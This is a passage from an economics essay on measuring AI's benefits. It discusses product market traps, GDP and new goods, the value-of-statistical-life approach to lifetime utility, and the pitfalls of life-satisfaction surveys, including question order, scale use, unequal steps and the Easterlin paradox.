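A student offered $50 to give up AI assumes that the rest of the class will keep it. If being the only one without a product is unpleasant, people will want compensation for losing it even when they would be better off if it had never existed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with TikTok and Instagram.

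They compare three situations. Let U be the value to someone of using a free product while others use it, and N the value of going without it while others use it. Set the value of a world in which nobody has it at zero. Then:

- individual surplus = U − N
- product market surplus = U

A person uses the product whenever U is greater than N. If being left out is bad enough, U can be negative and still exceed N. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because each user would prefer a world without the product but can't bring that about by quitting.

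The experiment involved more than 1,000 American college students and real money. Active TikTok users first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks, and the average was $55. They asked for $39 when told that the researchers would also offer other participating students at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they were asked about deactivating the accounts of all these students, including their own. Users were willing to pay $24 on average for this, and 60% were willing to pay something. With U at −$24 and individual surplus at $55, N must be about −$79. For Instagram, the average individual surplus was $47 and the product market surplus was −$6.

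These figures leave out people who don't use the product but are worse off because it exists. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that the average amount students would pay to shut down TikTok rose from $24 to $43 when students who were not on it were included. Students who used a product they wished didn't exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out.

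To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which do little to make non-users feel excluded. Users placed a large, positive value on keeping everyone's map apps, though less than on keeping their own.

The sample is a weaker point because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the apps more. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. They also think their estimates understate the trap, because students who were more confident that the mass shutdown would happen gave more negative valuations. Their averages still apply only to students willing to give up an app for a month.

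### Does the trap carry over to AI?

The $172 billion for AI is a sum of individual surpluses, like TikTok's $55. That sum would overstate the benefit if people use AI partly to avoid falling behind others who use it, the rat race Rojas described.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a race among parents of teenagers. Its two main experiments asked 1,992 parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. One parent in 100 received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer, which gave parents a reason to answer truthfully. In the first experiment, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every extra ten percentage points of teenagers using AI. It was more than 60% higher when 80% of teenagers used AI than when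 20% did.

The researchers also told some parents about a trial in which students who had used a chatbot for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when working without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but were willing to pay about as much as before. However, 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not heard about the trial. The result was somewhat less clear in the second experiment, where the warning slightly reduced demand.

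Follow-up experiments suggest that parents were not treating wide use as a sign of quality. Hearing that more teenagers used AI did not raise their opinion of it or make them less keen on a ban. When parents who favoured a ban explained why they still let their children use AI, the most common reason, given by about a fifth, was that children who did not use it would fall behind.

This is good evidence that some demand for AI in schools comes from competition. But it does not put a negative value on AI, as the TikTok experiment did for TikTok. The question about a ban was hypothetical and had no price attached, the parents were valuing a premium plan for somebody else, and most of the group that heard no warning did not want a ban.

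School is also unusually competitive. A better essay or job application matters partly because it is better than other people's. But 83% of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey look up information with AI, and someone who asks it for a recipe or help with a broken boiler loses nothing when the neighbours do the same. For these uses, AI is more like a map app. Other people's use can even help, for example by speeding up medical research, and then individual surplus understates the benefit. So the trap probably applies to part of the $172 billion, and measuring that part would require asking users what they would accept, or pay, for everyone to lose AI at once.

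### How a new good can lower GDP growth

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) accepts that a perfect survey that put a price on every new product would solve the usual problem of new goods in GDP. But Trammell argues that a deeper problem would remain in how statisticians combine the growth of many products into a single rate.

Real consumption growth is the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If food is 80% of spending and its quantity grows by 5%, it adds 4 percentage points to growth. This works well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way whether rich or poor. But real people don't, and a billionaire, for example, spends a far smaller share on food than someone who is hungry.

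Trammell's example starts with an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much of either in a day. In a simple version, c units of a good give c/(1 + c) units of utility, so 9 units of food give 0.9, 99 units give 0.99, and no amount gives more than 1. A person with 9 units of food could gain at most another 0.1 from more food, while a single unit of string quartets would give them 0.5.

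As food becomes plentiful, people therefore spend more of their money on music. Measured growth falls with it:

| Share of spending on string quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| Nearly 100% | 1.0% |

In a world without string quartets, growth would have stayed at 5% a year, which multiplies GDP by 11 in 50 years. At 1% a year, GDP rises by only 64% over that period. Yet people who have string quartets eat just as much food as they would without them, and they also have music. If the music later disappeared, GDP would fall further and end up lower than in an economy that had never had string quartets, although the two economies would produce exactly the same things.

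Trammell argues that GDP is a poor guide to which of two possible futures is better, because one may have more kinds of goods and the other more of the same goods. The Human Development Index and Jones and Klenow's measure have the same flaw, since they use national income or consumption. Trammell does not deny that richer countries are usually better places to live, or that people today are better off than a century ago.

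How often this happens depends on whether new goods grow more slowly than old ones. Trammell notes that semiconductors grew much faster. Other new goods may grow slowly because a fixed number of researchers has to divide its effort among more products, and because manufacturers have had less practice at making a new product cheaply.

Chatbots do not fit the string quartet example well so far, because their use has grown quickly and most people pay nothing for them. Since they are mostly free, they have almost no weight in the average, and GDP misses most of their benefit. The example would be more relevant if AI led to many new products and services that people pay for but that are slow to produce in quantity. Growth could then look disappointing while lives improved, so weak growth alone would not show that AI had failed.

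### Working back from the price of safety

In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), Trammell and the economist Charles Jones, who co-authored the consumption-equivalent measure, propose a method that avoids valuing each good separately. They infer how good life is from how much people will pay to avoid losing it.

They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives a simple case: if workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. Let W be the utility that a worker expects from the rest of their life, and m the utility of one more dollar. The $1,000 is just enough if its utility equals the expected loss:

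1,000 × m = W / 10,000

Rearranging gives W = 10,000,000 × m, or in general:

W = VSL × m

A rise in the VSL alone could mean that life has become better or that an extra dollar has become less useful, for instance because people are richer. To separate these, Trammell and Jones need to know how m changes. They get this from saving. A saver gives up one dollar now for 1 + i dollars in a year, where i is the interest rate, and values that future spending a little less because it comes later. The discount for waiting is called time preference, ρ. People should save up to the point where both options are equally good:

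m this year = m next year × (1 + i) / (1 + ρ)

With interest at 5% and time preference at 1%, an extra dollar must be worth about 4% less next year than it is now. In general m grows by roughly ρ − i each year, so:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + time preference − interest rate

The formula needs no price index, which is an advantage because statisticians have trouble adjusting prices for changes in quality. If inflation were three percentage points higher, VSL growth and the interest rate would each be three points higher, and the two increases would cancel out.

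Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. Applying a standard, unchanging utility function to consumption growth gives only about a doubling. They attribute the gap largely to new and better goods. For example, Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but no amount of money could have bought them then.

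Trammell and Jones's earlier slides, from March 2026, show how the formula works in each period. They use estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from census data on wages and job risks for 1940 to 1980, then link them to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. Results are in percent per year, before adjusting for inflation.

| Period | Growth in VSL | + Time preference | − Interest rate | = Growth in lifetime utility |
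|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) At 2.3% a year for 84 years, lifetime utility would have risen about sevenfold, somewhat more than the later paper's headline figure. But according to this series, the whole gain came before 1980, and lifetime utility has fallen by about a fifth since then.

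Few people would accept that an American's life was worth less in 2024 than in 1980, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the early estimates are for men aged 18 to 30, while the 2024 figure is for the general population and comes from a different method. Trammell had warned in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that little can be learned from joining the two. The slides also include a series in which the VSL rises in proportion to income. In that series, lifetime utility was 4.2 times its 1940 level in 1980, 3.2 times in 2000 and 5.1 times in 2024, so it rose overall after 1980 but dipped in between. The dip coincides with two decades of high interest rates and the recovery with two decades of mostly low ones, which suggests that the method reflects conditions in financial markets as well as changes in people's lives.

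The choice of interest rate matters even more over the full period. Trammell and Jones use the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a low return on Treasury bills in exchange for their convenience. With the income-based series, other choices give:

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024, as a multiple of 1940 |
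|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Adding two points lowers the estimate to the conventional doubling, and adding four implies, on the same data, that lifetime utility has more than halved. Time preference has an equal and opposite effect, and nobody can observe it directly. The paper fairly describes the calculation as "just suggestive".

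Trammell argues that the gap between the two approaches is too large for any one adjustment to explain. To test this, Trammell looks at 1940 to 1980, a period for which the VSL estimates come from a single method. With time preference set to zero and an assumed interest rate of about 7% a year, well above the average Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility still grows by 61%, against 46% on the conventional estimate. Trammell also considers explanations that have nothing to do with better lives. Americans may have become more afraid of death, for example because fewer believe in heaven. They may have changed their minds about how dangerous some jobs are. Or they may have saved out of fear of another Great Depression that never came, in which case an extra dollar lost its value faster than interest rates suggest. Trammell finds each of these somewhat plausible, and each would mean that utility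 rose less than the formula implies.

Trammell and Jones hope that the VSL will reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses. In principle it should, because the formula covers anything that makes life more worth living, including new medicines, chatbots, political freedom, cleaner air and lower crime. But it combines all of these into one number, so if the VSL rose quickly in the late 2020s, AI would be only one of many possible causes. The formula doesn't estimate how the VSL would have grown without AI. The VSL also depends on people's expectations, because W covers the rest of a person's life. Workers who thought AI would ruin their careers in ten years might value their lives less today.

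AI's effect so far is probably also too small for the method to detect. The $172 billion from the choice experiments is less than 1% of American consumption. Using the earlier figure that a year of life is worth about five years' consumption, a lasting gain of this size would raise lifetime utility by less than 0.2%. An error of 0.2 percentage points in one year's interest rate would change the result by as much. Applying the method to AI would require VSL estimates for similar groups with and without access to it, and a way to rule out other reasons the groups value safety differently.

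## How life-satisfaction questions work and where the answers go wrong

Researchers can ask people directly how good their lives are, instead of inferring it from wages, interest rates or the price people put on giving up a chatbot. The Gallup World Poll does this in more than 150 countries. According to *Inequality and Social Rank*, its interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is "the worst possible life for you", and to choose the step where they feel they stand now. Researchers call this the Cantril ladder, after Hadley Cantril, who published it in 1965.

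The other common question is about satisfaction. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) put a standard version to people in Britain and the United States: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Answers again run from 0 to 10. The economist Angus Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), suggests that the ladder may be the purer question, because the word "satisfied" invites people to report their mood. In three years of American data, people reported more enjoyment and less stress at weekends, but their ladder scores hardly changed, so the ladder does not just measure how someone's day is going.

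### From a life to a number

To answer either question, a person has to decide what counts as "life", recall some facts about it, compare them with a standard and choose a number, usually within seconds. The standard might be the neighbours, the person's own past or the best life they can imagine. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, whose work Deaton discusses, argued that people form an answer on the spot, so it depends on what happens to be on their minds. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* accepts that such influences exist but points out that people may also draw on more stable information.

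Economists use the term "reporting function" for the link between a person's actual state and the number they give. To treat the average of these numbers as average well-being, researchers have to assume that the function does not depend on the rest of the questionnaire, that it is the same for everyone, and that each step on the scale stands for an equal amount of well-being. All three assumptions are false to some degree, and how much that matters depends on what the researchers want to compare. The function may also change over decades, which the next section discusses.

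### Asking about politics first

From January 2008, Gallup telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day and asked them the ladder question. Because 2008 was an election year, interviewers first asked about politics, such as how people planned to vote. A year later, Gallup dropped the political questions for a random half of the sample. Deaton compared the two halves and found that people asked about politics placed themselves about 0.6 of a step lower.

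This is a very large effect. Unemployed people in the same poll scored about 0.8 of a step lower than full-time employees, so about three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much. The poll also covered the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. By Deaton's corrected figures, the average ladder score fell by 0.08, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. It was lower in between, but Deaton concluded that the political questions had a much larger effect than even the worst of the crisis.

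In April 2009, Gallup added a buffer question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives. The average ladder score rose by as much as would normally accompany a doubling of GDP per person, the largest change in the three years. On an uncorrected chart, Americans seemed to have recovered from the crisis by that spring, while unemployment was still rising. The gap between the two halves of the sample shrank to less than 0.1 of a step. However, the World Happiness Report (2013) warns that a buffer question can itself affect people's answers, for instance by making them think mainly about their family and relationships.

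The earlier data were harder to correct because everyone interviewed in 2008 had heard the political questions. Deaton and Gallup's analysts used what people said later in the interview about their standard of living to estimate how they would have answered without those questions. Gallup then raised its 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8. But the political questions had also affected the later answers, even with about 16 questions in between. People who had been asked about politics were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Deaton made a second adjustment for this, so the figure of 7.07 for January 2008 is an estimate that depends on a model.

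The political questions lowered some people's scores more than others', which made comparisons between groups unreliable. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered scores only among people who disapproved of that direction. The political questions also changed the relation between age and well-being, in favour of older people. An AI survey could have the same problem if it asked about job losses before life satisfaction, since the question would probably affect worried people most.

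Survey designers can avoid much of this by always putting the life question first, but they can't control the news. Ladder scores followed the stock market closely between 2008 and 2010, although most Americans had no money in it. People may have reasonably taken falling share prices as a sign of trouble ahead. Deaton thought it more plausible that the news affected answers much as the political questions did, by changing what was on people's minds, and concluded that such measures "pick up the circuses but miss the bread". On that view, a month of headlines about AI and layoffs could lower the national average before anyone had lost a job.

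### When one person's 7 is another's 8

Some people give high numbers to everything, and others avoid the ends of a scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these habits with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In one set, people rated how dark grey circles were, from 0 to 100. In others, they rated the curviness of lines, the size of a region on an invented map, or a described situation, such as having a certain kind of memory. If two people look at the same circle and one says 60 and the other 75, the difference is unlikely to come from how their lives are going.

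Each of the 3,358 respondents, all Americans recruited online, answered 18 of these questions. Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe a person's habits fairly well. The shifter is how far someone's answers lie above or below other people's around the middle of the range. The stretcher is how widely they spread their answers out. Leaving out random error:

reported score = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common score − 60)

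The common score is what the average respondent would report in the same situation, and 60 is the score around which people were found to stretch or compress their answers. If the average respondent would rate a life at 80, someone with a shifter of +8 and a stretcher of 1.3 would report 60 + 8 + 1.3 × 20 = 94, while someone with a shifter of −8 and a stretcher of 0.7 would report 66. Neither person is unusual, since each is about one standard deviation from the average on both numbers, but their reports differ by 28 points even though their lives are equally good.

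Differences in how individuals use the scale matter less when researchers compare groups. Age, income, education and other measured characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in how far people shift their answers up or down the scale (the shifter) and 14% of the variation in how widely they spread them (the stretcher). Most of the variation was therefore between people within the same group, and much of that averages out. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for scale use, the estimated links between life satisfaction and income, unemployment, marriage and religiosity barely changed.

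The adjustment mattered more for anxiety, where it changed several estimates. The groups used the scale in much the same way around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differed more around 55, near the average for freedom from anxiety. If the adjustment makes little difference to one question, a researcher therefore can't assume the same of another question with the same scale.

The adjustment changed measured inequality in well-being the most, reducing the variance of the scores by more than half. About four-fifths of that reduction came from removing random response error, and the rest from correcting for differences in scale use. A study that reported AI had made life satisfaction more unequal would need to rule out that people had become more careless about answering surveys.

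There is some evidence that the adjustment works. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100, then to give it in feet and inches. Before adjustment, a one-standard-deviation difference in height in feet and inches went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in rated height. After adjustment the figure was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. But the method corrects only for habits that people apply to all kinds of questions, which account for roughly three-fifths of the differences in scale use, so the adjusted score would still be wrong for someone who rates circles generously but their own life harshly.

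These respondents all lived in one country, so the study cannot show whether, say, the French and the Brazilians use the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues cite a finding that countries' average well-being scores are related to their schools' pass marks, presumably because both reflect local habits with numbers. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* notes earlier evidence that response styles differ only slightly between regions, but that evidence concerns Gallup's questions about yesterday's feelings, which leave less room for such habits than an 11-step ladder.

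According to Deaton, average ladder scores range from 3–4 in Togo, Benin and Chad to about 8 in Denmark. A standard deviation of the shifter among Americans is less than one step on such a ladder, so countries would have to differ enormously in how people use the scale to explain a gap of more than four steps, but such differences could easily explain a gap of 0.3 between two rich countries. Comparing how scores change within each country is safer, since a stable shifter then cancels out. The stretcher does not cancel out, because a country where people spread their answers widely will report a larger change for the same improvement in life.

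### Whether the steps are equal

Suppose that everyone did use the scale in the same way. An average would still depend on the distance between the steps. In this invented example, 100 people say how happy they are before and after some change:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 3 | Average if they count as 1, 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
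| Before | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.10 | 2.70 |
| After | 12 | 62 | 26 | 2.14 | 2.66 |

Eight fewer people choose the lowest answer and four fewer choose the highest. Average happiness rises if the answers are scored in equal steps, but falls if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than twice as large as the one below it. Both scorings keep the answers in order, and the survey does not show which is right.

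*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness between groups. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so a group's average also depends on how happiness is spread within each range. Researchers could assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, or a log-normal one, which has a long tail of extremely happy people. Bond and Lang show that this assumption changes the conclusions about whether men have become happier relative to women, and whether an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods made people happier. They conclude that, without strong extra assumptions, survey answers in a few categories cannot rank groups by average happiness.

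Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that changing the distances between answers can reverse a result only if the change being studied has opposite effects at different points on the scale. In the table, the share of people above the lowest answer rises from 80% to 88%, while the share giving the highest answer falls from 30% to 26%. If both had risen, average happiness would have gone up whatever the distances between answers. Researchers can check for opposite effects by looking at each cut-off on the scale.

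As GDP per person grew in the United States between 1973 and 2006, fewer Americans said they were "not too happy", but fewer also said they were "very happy". If the steps between answers are treated as equal, average happiness fell slightly with growth. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even in the most extreme case, where "pretty happy" and "very happy" count as the same, the rise would not have been statistically significant. Bond and Lang did get a significant reversal with these data, because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on this variation highly speculative. Later evidence supports their view. When Kaiser and Lepinteur measured life satisfaction on both a stepped and a continuous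 scale, the two gave nearly identical results.

That leaves the question of how unequal the steps are in people's minds. Kaiser and Lepinteur had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States answer the life-satisfaction question, then arrange the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The sliders started in random positions so as not to suggest an answer. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, where a single gap takes up the whole line:

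score = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how careless answers were treated. About 36% of the careful respondents said they had wanted perfectly equal gaps, and very few scored above 0.5.

People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also tried other methods. In one, they compared people's ratings of their height and weight with the actual measurements. Most of these methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17, though one estimate based on weight was 0.235. The reversal in the invented example requires a score of at least 0.33 on the same measure, so it is possible but not very likely. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are for scales with 11 answers, and Kaiser and Vendrik think that people depart further from equal steps when there are only three.

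Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals to see how many could change sign. About 60% can if the answers are only a ranking, with steps of any size between them. About 25% can if the steps are no more unequal than Kaiser and Lepinteur had measured. Four-fifths of the estimates were for background variables that the papers had not printed. Among the estimates on which papers based their conclusions, almost none of those significant at the 5% level changed sign when the steps stayed within the plausible range that had been measured.

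Statistical significance is less robust. About 85% of the results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, could lose their significance with plausible steps. Economists generally accept similar scales for trust and attitudes to risk, but estimates based on those scales were at least as easy to reverse as those for happiness.

The size of one effect relative to another is the least reliable result. Across studies that measured both, the effect of unemployment was between two and five times that of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, depending on which plausible steps between points on the answer scale Kaiser and Lepinteur assumed. Using American data, they calculated that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed if the steps were equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 with other plausible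 steps. Researchers can use the surveys to show that unemployment hurts, but much less reliably to show how much income growth would compensate for it, which weakens the case for basing an index's weights on life-satisfaction data.

### What the answers get right

Satisfaction scores would not predict people's behavior if they were mostly noise. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's satisfaction with areas of life such as their job or home predicts whether they later leave them. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point difference went with a similar change in quitting anywhere on the scale. This is evidence that the steps between points are roughly equal, but it assumes that quitting rises evenly with dissatisfaction. It also concerns parts of life that people can leave, so it is less direct evidence about satisfaction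 with life as a whole.

Answers about life as a whole also vary with people's circumstances in the ways one would expect. Unemployed people rate their lives lower, even after researchers account for their lower income, and average ladder scores rise with countries' GDP per person, with a correlation of 0.83. Deaton used the differences between individual Americans to predict how the financial crisis should have changed the national average. A 5% fall in income and a rise of five percentage points in unemployment implied a drop of 0.06, close to the drop of 0.08 in the corrected data. But 0.06 is a tiny change for such a large economic shock, and only a very large survey can detect it.

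### How large a change a survey can detect

Individual ladder scores have a standard deviation of about 2. With a random sample of 1,000 people, which is what the World Poll interviews in a typical country each year, the average has a standard error of 2/√1,000, or 0.063. A comparison of two years includes the error from both. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level, for which the change has to be 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison:

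smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √2 × 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.25

This is about four times the drop that Deaton predicted for the financial crisis.

Now suppose that everyone's income rises by 1%. In the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur combined, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, which means multiplying income by 2.7, went with an average rise in well-being of 0.16 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.32 steps. A 1% rise in income would then raise the average score by about 0.003, and detecting it would take:

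people per year = 2 × (2.8 × 2/0.003)² ≈ 7 million

The table shows the same calculation for surveys of different sizes. The figure for the largest American survey comes from *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*.

| People interviewed in each period | Smallest detectable change | Rise in income that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (World Poll, one country, one year) | 0.25 | about 120% |
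| 30,000 (Gallup's daily American poll, one month) | 0.046 | 15% |
| 352,000 (the same poll in its largest year) | 0.013 | 4% |
| 7 million | 0.003 | 1% |

The 7 million is a rough figure. Deaton's American data show a somewhat larger effect of income, 0.41 steps for each unit of its logarithm, which would reduce the number of people needed to about 4 million. But such estimates compare richer people with poorer ones at one point in time, and Deaton warns that they are probably too high, partly because happier people may go on to earn more. If the true effect were half as large, the survey would need four times as many people.

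The survey-based estimate of what chatbots are worth to Americans, $172 billion a year, was about 0.6% of GDP. If a benefit or harm of that size affected life satisfaction as an equal change in income does, no existing survey could detect it in the national average. Even a severe harm may barely change the average if it affects few people. If AI put one adult in a hundred out of work, and each of their scores dropped by 0.8 of a step, the national score would fall by 0.008, and detecting that would take a survey of nearly a million people a year.

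Larger samples also don't reduce the other errors. Gallup's buffer question removed most of the effect of asking about politics, but a remaining difference of even 0.05 of a step would be more than 15 times the effect of a 1% rise in income. The effect of an AI tool is easier to detect in an experiment that gives the tool to a random half of its participants, because both halves answer the same questionnaire in the same week and chance spreads generous and harsh raters roughly equally between them. If the tool raised its users' life satisfaction by 0.1 of a step, about 6,300 people in each half would be enough to detect it.

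## Why reported satisfaction can stay flat while lives improve

Even a large survey can show that lives have improved only if a satisfaction rating of 7 means the same today as it did twenty years ago. Economists began to question whether it does because of a puzzle Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any one time, richer people and richer countries were happier, but in the long run happiness did not rise in step with income. According to O'Connor (2026), in *Richard A. Easterlin*, the economist Moses Abramovitz coined the name "Easterlin paradox" in 1979.

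### Does growth raise satisfaction?

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested whether average satisfaction rose more over the long run in countries where income per person grew faster. In 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise satisfaction by one point. In 96 countries in the Gallup World Poll, with an average of 14 years of data, it would take 500 years. Neither relationship was statistically significant.

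These periods are so long partly because an extra percentage point of growth a year takes a century to multiply income by 2.7. In Deaton's American data, people with 2.7 times as much income scored about 0.41 steps higher on the ladder. If growth raised scores by the same amount, a one-step rise would still take about 250 years. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore found a quarter to a half of the effect that differences between individuals imply. With so few countries, it is hard to tell such a small effect from either zero or the full amount.

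By contrast, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) that happiness rose as countries' economies grew. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, found that satisfaction rose with income by about the same amount whether they compared people, countries or years, although the estimates over time were less precise. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, Wolfers accuses Easterlin of mistaking a failure to find an effect for proof that there is none. Three heads in a row, for example, are too few tosses to show whether a coin is fair. Wolfers adds that satisfaction rose with growth in eight of nine European countries between 1973 and 2007.

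Easterlin and O'Connor reply that their critics use periods that are too short. Satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers with the economy, so ten years of data may capture little more than one recovery. For the same reason, they leave out 13 formerly communist countries where surveys began around or after the low point of the economic collapse. If those countries are included, the relationship between growth and satisfaction becomes significant. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, also points out that nearly every economy grows over several decades, so a rise in satisfaction over the same period proves little. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average satisfaction fell.

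Wolfers is right that the data don't rule out a modest effect of growth on satisfaction. But satisfaction has responded weakly to very large increases in income, and that needs explaining either way. The paradox can hold even where satisfaction rises. O'Connor notes that satisfaction has risen over long periods in most countries, but not reliably more in those that grew faster.

### Two explanations of a flat line

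Suppose that well-being came in units that someone could count. A person has 50 units, and the best life they can imagine would give them 80, so they place themselves at 10 × 50/80 = 6.25 on the ladder. Years later they are much richer and choose 6.25 again. This could have happened in two ways:

| | Earlier | Later, with adaptation | Later, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual well-being | 50 | 50 | 70 |
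| Best life they can imagine | 80 | 80 | 112 |
| Score out of 10 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Adaptation happens when people's feelings return towards their earlier level after their circumstances change. For example, someone gets used to being richer and feels no better than before. Rescaling is a change in what people mean by the points on the scale. For example, someone feels 40% better but gives their life the same score, because the best life they can imagine has also improved by 40%.

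Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference in two formulas, where c is a person's circumstances, a their aspirations, h the well-being they feel and f the reporting function:

adaptation: score = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), a)

With adaptation, higher aspirations make people feel worse. With rescaling, they change only the number people give.

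Easterlin thought that feelings themselves had not improved, mainly because people compare themselves with others. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall seems tall in India but not in the United States, and an income seems high or low next to other people's. If everyone's income rises together, nobody's seems higher than before. O'Connor also mentions that growth may have brought pollution, inequality and distrust that cancelled out its benefits. In that case the flat scores would be accurate, and we would not need a change in standards to explain them.

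Mark Fabian, who studies well-being, calls rescaling "scale norming". According to Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Fabian argues that people sometimes rescale on purpose, for instance when they practise gratitude by comparing themselves with someone who is ill. Fabian concludes that satisfaction scores are not a sound guide for policy. Harrison replies that such habits need not distort a national average, but that a general rise in aspirations would. The ladder question may be especially prone to rescaling because, as Brookings' *More on the Easterlin Paradox* points out, it asks people to compare their life with the best one they can imagine.

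### Rebuilding the American series

Prati and Senik use people's memories to try to correct for rescaling. Between 1959 and 2008, 19 American surveys asked people where they stood on the ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. In every survey, people on average rated the present higher, typically by about three-quarters of a point. If they had climbed that much every five years on a fixed ladder, the average would have gone from 6.6 to about 14, but it hardly moved.

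Prati and Senik assume that people remember roughly how they felt but rate it by today's standards. In 1959–63 the average score was 6.59. In 1964–68 people gave their current lives 6.81, but their lives five years earlier only 5.92. After adding 0.12 for a typical error of memory, the same past life had gone from 6.59 to 6.04, so each step of the ladder now stood for more well-being. On the original scale, the new score was:

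6.81 × 6.59 / (5.92 + 0.12) = 7.43

This version stretches the scale, since the best possible life improves while the worst stays the same. In the other version, both ends move up by the same amount, which gives 6.81 + (6.59 − 5.92 − 0.12) = 7.36. Prati and Senik repeat the calculation for each five-year period. By 2004–08 the average reported score was 7.11, which corresponds to 17.2 on the 1959 scale if the scale stretched and 12.7 if it shifted. Well-being would have risen to 2.6 and 1.9 times its original level, respectively, while GDP per person rose to 2.7 times its original level.

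One input looks doubtful. For 1998, Prati and Senik list a current score of 7.10 and a remembered score of 5.70, but they give the difference as 0.40 instead of 1.40. If the remembered score should have been 6.70, the final figures would fall to about 14.7 and 11.7, which would still be a large rise.

The correction can also lower scores, as it did for the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and for the war in Ukraine:

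| | Reported score | Reconstructed score |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
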